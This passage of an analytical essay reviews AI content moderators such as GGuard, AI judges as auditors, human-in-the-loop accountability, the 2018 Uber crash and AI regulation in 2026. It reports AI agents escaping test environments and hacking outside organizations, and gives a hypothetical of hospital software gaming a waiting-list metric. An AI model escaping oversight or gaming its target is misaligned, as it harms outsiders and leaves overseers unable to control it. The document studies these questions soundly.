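In the abstract, GGuard has a macro F1 of 0.832, against 0.64 for OpenAI's moderator and 0.61 for Llama Guard. But a more detailed table in the same paper lists F1 scores for prompts of 0.828 on unsafe text and 0.723 on safe text, which average 0.776. That is still higher than the other two systems, but by a smaller margin. On responses, GGuard's recall for unsafe text is only 0.462, so it misses more than half of the harmful answers. Readers can find these problems because the team published the breakdown, which is a good argument for model cards.

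GGuard also had an advantage because its training and test examples came from the same 13 sources. Such an advantage can be large. WildGuard, another moderator, scores 0.889 on its own test but 0.278 on *GuardEval*. On five outside datasets, which are a fairer test, GGuard averaged 0.782, ahead of OpenAI's moderator at 0.703 and Llama Guard at 0.66.

The results on fairness are worse. GGuard wrongly blocked harmless text mentioning Black or Muslim people at a rate 45 to 49 percentage points higher than similar text about nonbinary people. The difference between diverse and inclusive data may explain part of this. Muslims appear often in collections of hate speech, mostly as its targets, and a model trained on such text could learn to treat any mention of them as a sign of hate speech. Machlovi and colleagues conclude that diverse data improves fairness, but they report false-alarm rates only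 for GGuard, so they have no baseline to show an improvement.

Whoever deploys a moderator also has to decide how cautious it should be. At a strict setting, GGuard let through 10% of unsafe prompts and blocked 31% of safe ones. At a permissive setting, it let through 35% of unsafe prompts but blocked only 8% of safe ones. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a test of moderators that handle several kinds of media, shows how a single score can hide this trade-off. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, a small model, had a respectable safety score of 80.3 but the worst usefulness score, because it flagged so much harmless material.

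### Whether AI judges can serve as auditors

AI judges appeal as auditors because they are cheap and can read everything. They seem most useful when a claim is clearly right or wrong. In the Islamic study, the first judge caught an essay citing "There is no compulsion in religion" as Qur'an 2:62 instead of 2:256. It logged the correct verse, so a person can verify the correction in a minute.

It was less convincing on questions where scholars disagree. One essay stated that Islam doesn't explicitly forbid birthday celebrations, and the judge marked this as only partly confirmed because one website treats them as forbidden. Another website might have led to a different mark, and a search tool shouldn't be choosing between religious authorities.

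Language can affect the verdict too. *Evaluating Multilingual, Context-Aware Guardrails*, a report from Mozilla.ai, found that AI guardrails scored English and Farsi responses differently under identical policies. An auditor with that fault would hold a company to different standards depending on its users' language.

An AI judge has no authority to demand answers or impose consequences, so it also can't be the forum in Bovens's sense. A forum can use one, provided that some person or institution answers for the choice of judge and of the standard it applies. That responsibility matters even when the AI has a minor role. Where the source datasets for *GuardEval* had conflicting or very ambiguous labels, the team held a vote among the original label, OpenAI's moderator and Llama Guard. The two AI moderators could therefore outvote the human label, and both were among the moderators being tested.

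In their plans for future work, Machlovi and colleagues suggest a better way to divide moderation between people and AI. They would measure how much human annotators disagree about each item using entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. If ten people all call a comment safe, its entropy is 0. If one dissents, it is about 0.47 bits, and an even split gives the maximum of 1 bit. Human reviewers would get the items with high entropy, and AI would handle more of the rest. The team has not yet done this, and it removed from *GuardEval* the examples whose labels it could not reconcile, which were probably some of the most important cases for testing a moderator.

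## Human control, regulation and who answers for harm

The *GuardEval* team proposes sending disputed comments to human reviewers and leaving routine ones to software, which is a small example of hybrid intelligence. Qadir and colleagues argue for hybrid intelligence more generally in the 2022 article, drawing on work by Ece Kamar and by Dominik Dellermann and colleagues. They think hybrids will probably be necessary until AI matures into artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across all intellectual tasks.

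### The argument for keeping people involved

Three premises support their argument:

1. People are morally responsible for what AI does, and algorithms are not.
2. People and machines have different strengths. People have intuition and common sense, while machines are better at analysis and computation.
3. AI is "nowhere close" to AGI, so people will keep their advantage in general-purpose intelligence for some time.

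They conclude that people should stay "in the loop", and that people and AI together, with the right division of tasks, are more reliable than AI alone.

The claims about strengths and AGI are about performance. The claim about responsibility would hold even if a machine did the job perfectly, but it doesn't imply that a person must take part in each decision. The owner of an elevator, for example, is responsible for its safety without riding in it. Moral responsibility requires somebody who chose to use the system, could have chosen otherwise, and has to answer for the result.

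The article's example is a convoy of two trucks, developed by the company Locomation. One driver steers the lead truck while the other rests off duty, and the second truck follows the first. This is a sensible division of labor because the lead driver has a real job to do and isn't just waiting for a machine to fail. But suppose a car cuts in between the trucks and the second one hits it. Neither driver was controlling that truck. The lead driver may not have seen the car, and the other driver may have been asleep.

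### The Uber crash and the "moral crumple zone"

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A person becomes a moral crumple zone when they take the blame for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

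The Uber crash of March 2018 is a partial example. A self-driving test car hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, at night. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety operator, was behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that the software had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. But it kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object, and discarded the record of her movement each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The smart-cities survey's plastic-bag explanation is less accurate. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, and had reduced the crew from two people to one.

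Vasquez had spent much of the trip looking at her phone. The board named her inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis to charge the company. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

She was partly to blame, because she had a brake pedal and a duty to watch the road. But Uber designed a job that people do badly, watching a car that rarely needed help, and relied on her to do it well. Only she faced a criminal court. Putting a person in the loop can therefore make accountability worse if it gives the authorities a convenient defendant and the company a reason to stop looking for its own mistakes.

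### Whether people and AI do better together

According to the 2022 article, people and AI can achieve more together than either could alone. The first large test of this claim was a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* They screened 5,126 papers and kept 74, which reported 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and the experiments yielded 370 comparisons in total.

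The researchers used Hedges' *g* to combine results from such different tasks. It is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. A *g* of 0.5 means one group did better by half a standard deviation. The same team published an update, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), which covers generative AI and draws on 420 papers, almost all of them different from those in the earlier study.

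| People working with AI, compared with | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Whichever was better alone, people or AI | −0.23 | −0.35 |

AI usually helped people, but people and AI together usually did worse than the better of the two alone. The second figure for 2026 rests on only 171 of the update's 1,955 comparisons, because few of the newer experiments tested AI by itself. AI agents did nearly all the searching and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

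In the 2024 data, people and AI working together beat either alone when people were better at the task than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). In one experiment that used the same setup for several tasks, people classified pictures of birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

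In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Many people picture this arrangement when they hear "human in the loop", but it may be a poor design. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance. They showed a small gain that could have been due to chance, but in the 2026 update, dividing the labor was associated with better results, which favors the truck convoy over the safety operator.

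Some teams of people and AI do better than either does without the other. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), a standard mathematical method and a language model made recommendations about stock, and a person then placed the order. The full team scored 0.534, about 10% more than the 0.484 scored by the better of two smaller teams, one without the person and one without the language model.

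Qadir and colleagues also suggest consulting a crowd instead of one person, so that individual biases cancel out. This works for errors that differ from person to person. Averaging 100 independent guesses cuts the random error to a tenth, but if all 100 people overestimate a risk by ten points, the average will also be ten points too high. Qadir and colleagues warn that a lack of diversity can make a crowd's judgment worse. Reviewers who all consult the same AI may also share the same errors, even if they are a diverse group.

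### What more capable AI does to the argument

The premise that AI is nowhere close to AGI has become harder to defend. By December 2026, AI agents often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. In *Why would you ruin your career?*, Live Science (2026) reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The article also relies on Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers play logical games easily but struggle to match a toddler's perception and movement. That gap is narrowing too. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid, and the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts.

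AI's abilities are still uneven, so people remain the stronger partner in some work. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, those tasks will increasingly resemble the hotel-review example rather than the bird example. Performance will then justify human involvement in fewer cases, and in some it will be a reason against it.

The argument from moral responsibility still applies to more capable algorithms, because they can't be held to account either and someone will have to answer for them. Qadir and colleagues should therefore not have treated AGI as the point at which hybrids might become unnecessary. If having a human decide makes the results slightly less accurate, a society might reasonably accept that for the sake of accountability, but only if the person has real control.

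### The paradox of automation

Qadir has since examined one of the main threats to that control, the loss of human skill through automation. In *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, Qadir and Mumtaz (2026) apply research on automation to AI tutors. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which argued that automation makes skilled human judgment more important while weakening it. Machines take over the routine work that keeps people in practice, leaving people to monitor the machine and step in when something unusual goes wrong, which is when they most need the skill.

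Monitoring is hard because failures are rare. A reviewer who checks 200 decisions a day from a system that errs once in 1,000 will encounter about one mistake in a five-day week. In experiments that Qadir and Mumtaz attribute to Linda Skitka and colleagues, people using very reliable but imperfect automated aids missed 55% of the events the aids failed to flag and followed wrong advice almost every time. People can also trust algorithms too little. After seeing an algorithm make a mistake, they may lose confidence in it faster than they would in a person. Novices tend to rely on AI too much and experts too little.

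The paper's most striking evidence for the loss of skill is a study from the Wharton business school. Students with access to generative AI did better in practice sessions, but when they lost that access they scored 17% lower on exams than students who had never had it. These students failed to acquire a skill, which is a little different from experts losing one. The harm also seems to depend on how the AI is designed, as Qadir and Mumtaz cite a randomized trial in which a carefully structured AI tutor outperformed traditional teaching.

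Their own data provide little evidence about any of this. They analyzed 104,984 YouTube comments, about two-thirds of them on philosophical debates between AI characters and the rest on engineering tutorials made by people. Comments on moral debates were more polarized than those on abstract philosophy, which they took as a sign that audiences trust AI less on questions of value. But people argue about morality whoever is speaking. The AI debates and the engineering tutorials also differ in both subject and creator, so comparing them can't separate the two effects. They did not measure whether the commenters had learned or forgotten anything.

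The older research is enough to support the practical point that an organization relying on human oversight has to keep its overseers competent. It can do this, for example, by having them decide some cases without the AI and by planting errors to see whether they notice. This takes time, so an organization that wants the savings from automation will always be tempted to skip it.

### Whether human involvement solves value alignment

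The 2022 article goes further, claiming in one sentence that keeping people in the loop can avoid the value alignment problem, which is the difficulty of getting AI to pursue what people actually want. It cites Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* but doesn't explain how keeping people in the loop would achieve this.

A person with a veto can block a harmful action if she recognizes it in time, but the system's goal stays the same, and she may not see the harm. Suppose a hospital's software has the goal of shortening the waiting list, and does so by repeatedly sending complicated cases back for more tests. A manager who sees only the shorter list will approve. She may approve even if she sees the problem, because her bonus depends on the list. Qadir's account of surveillance capitalism makes this worry more serious, because there the people overseeing the systems work for the companies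 that profit from the harm.

In 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and hacked other organizations, as Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. People had set up those tests and were nominally in charge. Human oversight can limit the damage from a misaligned system, but it doesn't remove the misalignment.

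### Decisions made before the crash

When a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash, it may have to hit one person or another within a fraction of a second. A human has no time to decide, so somebody has to set the rule in advance. Elmahjub and Qadir (2023), in *How to program autonomous vehicle (AV) crash algorithms*, address this choice through *maṣlaḥa*, the Islamic legal concept of public welfare. They argue that Western ethics has dominated the debate, although people in many cultures will use the cars. They find two views about preserving life in the work of classical Muslim jurists. One resembles deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong whatever their results, and the other resembles consequentialism, which judges acts by their results.

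The two views could require different software, so someone has to choose between them before a manufacturer can install "Islamic ethics." That person or body, rather than a passenger, is the one to question after a crash. Kasap (2025), in *Philosophical grounds for regulating the lawful operation of autonomous vehicles*, proposes mandatory ethical settings that minimize overall damage and avoid discrimination by sex, wealth or age. Lawmakers would then answer for the rule and manufacturers for following it. *Autonomous Vehicles and Tortious Liability* considers who pays the victim under Islamic law.

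### Institutions and soft law

Qadir's case for institutions begins with Kentaro Toyama's book *Geek Heresy* (2015), which draws on a decade of work on technology for development in India. Toyama argues that technology amplifies the abilities people already have, so it does not make them more equal. In an invented example, a tool that doubles everyone's capacity raises one person from 2 to 4 and another from 10 to 20, so the gap between them grows from 8 to 16. Ahmad and colleagues similarly argue that technology helps cities only when combined with "analog complements" such as mature institutions and well-designed policies.

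The same should be true of accountability tools. A well-staffed regulator can do much more with model cards and audit files than a weak one, which may have nobody to read them.

For international rules, Qadir and colleagues turn to a 2018 proposal by Olivia Erdélyi and Judy Goldsmith for an international AI organization. It would begin as an informal forum of governments with a small administration, and would issue soft law, meaning non-binding guidelines and standards, which governments could later turn into binding law. Erdélyi and Goldsmith accept that states will not readily share information about their most advanced AI or give up decisions about AI weapons.

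Governments can agree on a guideline faster than on a treaty, and can revise it when the technology changes. But the article calls company guidelines toothless because nobody enforces them, and an organization that issues only recommendations would have the same problem. A government that gains from ignoring a guideline is also unlikely to vote to make it binding.

European experience suggests that soft law works better when binding law backs it. Most of the relevant developers of the most advanced models have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, according to the European Commission. They had good reason to sign because the code is a way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act already imposes, and the Commission must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Erdélyi and Goldsmith's organization would have to start without binding law behind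 it.

### The law at the end of 2026

In 2022, Qadir and colleagues complained that for the most part no central authority, national or international, could seriously enforce AI ethics. They acknowledged that the EU's data-protection law had penalties companies couldn't ignore, but the EU had no equivalent for AI. It now has the AI Act, and the Commission's AI Office began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026 (*Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

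The office can demand information, get access to a model for testing, require a developer to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent violations. Giving misleading answers is also grounds for a fine. The developer has a right to a hearing first, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This arrangement is very close to accountability in Bovens's sense.

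It is less clear how often the office will use these powers. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks the powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over advanced AI, but cites a report that found the office's staff and budget inadequate for enforcement.

The escaped agents are the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. The Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October and was still assessing their replies on December 6. Stanciuc cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The Act exempts research, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. If it doesn't, a company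 would not have to answer under this law for harm it causes outsiders before releasing a product.

American states have passed narrower laws, described in *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026).

| State law | In force from | Main duties of large AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
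| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028 |

The Illinois audits come closest to what Qadir's proposals needed, because they bring in an examiner the developer doesn't employ. New York's maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation looks small next to the $1.5 billion European fine that a company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face.

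These laws mostly concern the largest developers and the most serious dangers. Qadir's everyday cases, such as a refused loan, depend on the AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, a category that includes credit-assessment software. Those rules require human oversight. Constantino argues in *Accountable AI* that accountability depends on the duties of the organizations that deploy a system as well as those that develop it. But the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Until the rules apply, a bank in Europe doesn't have to meet the Act's standard for oversight, whether or not a clerk reviews the software's decisions.

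The 2022 complaint still holds internationally. On November 23, 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, 2026, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). His proposal is more ambitious than the informal forum Erdélyi and Goldsmith had in mind, and governments have not yet agreed to it.
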